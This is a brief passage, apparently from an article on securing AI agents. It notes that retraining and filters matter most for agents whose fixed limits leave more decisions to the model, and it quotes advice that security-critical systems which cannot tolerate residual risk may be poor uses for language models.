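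Retraining and filters matter most for the second kind of agent, because its fixed limits leave more decisions to the model. David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
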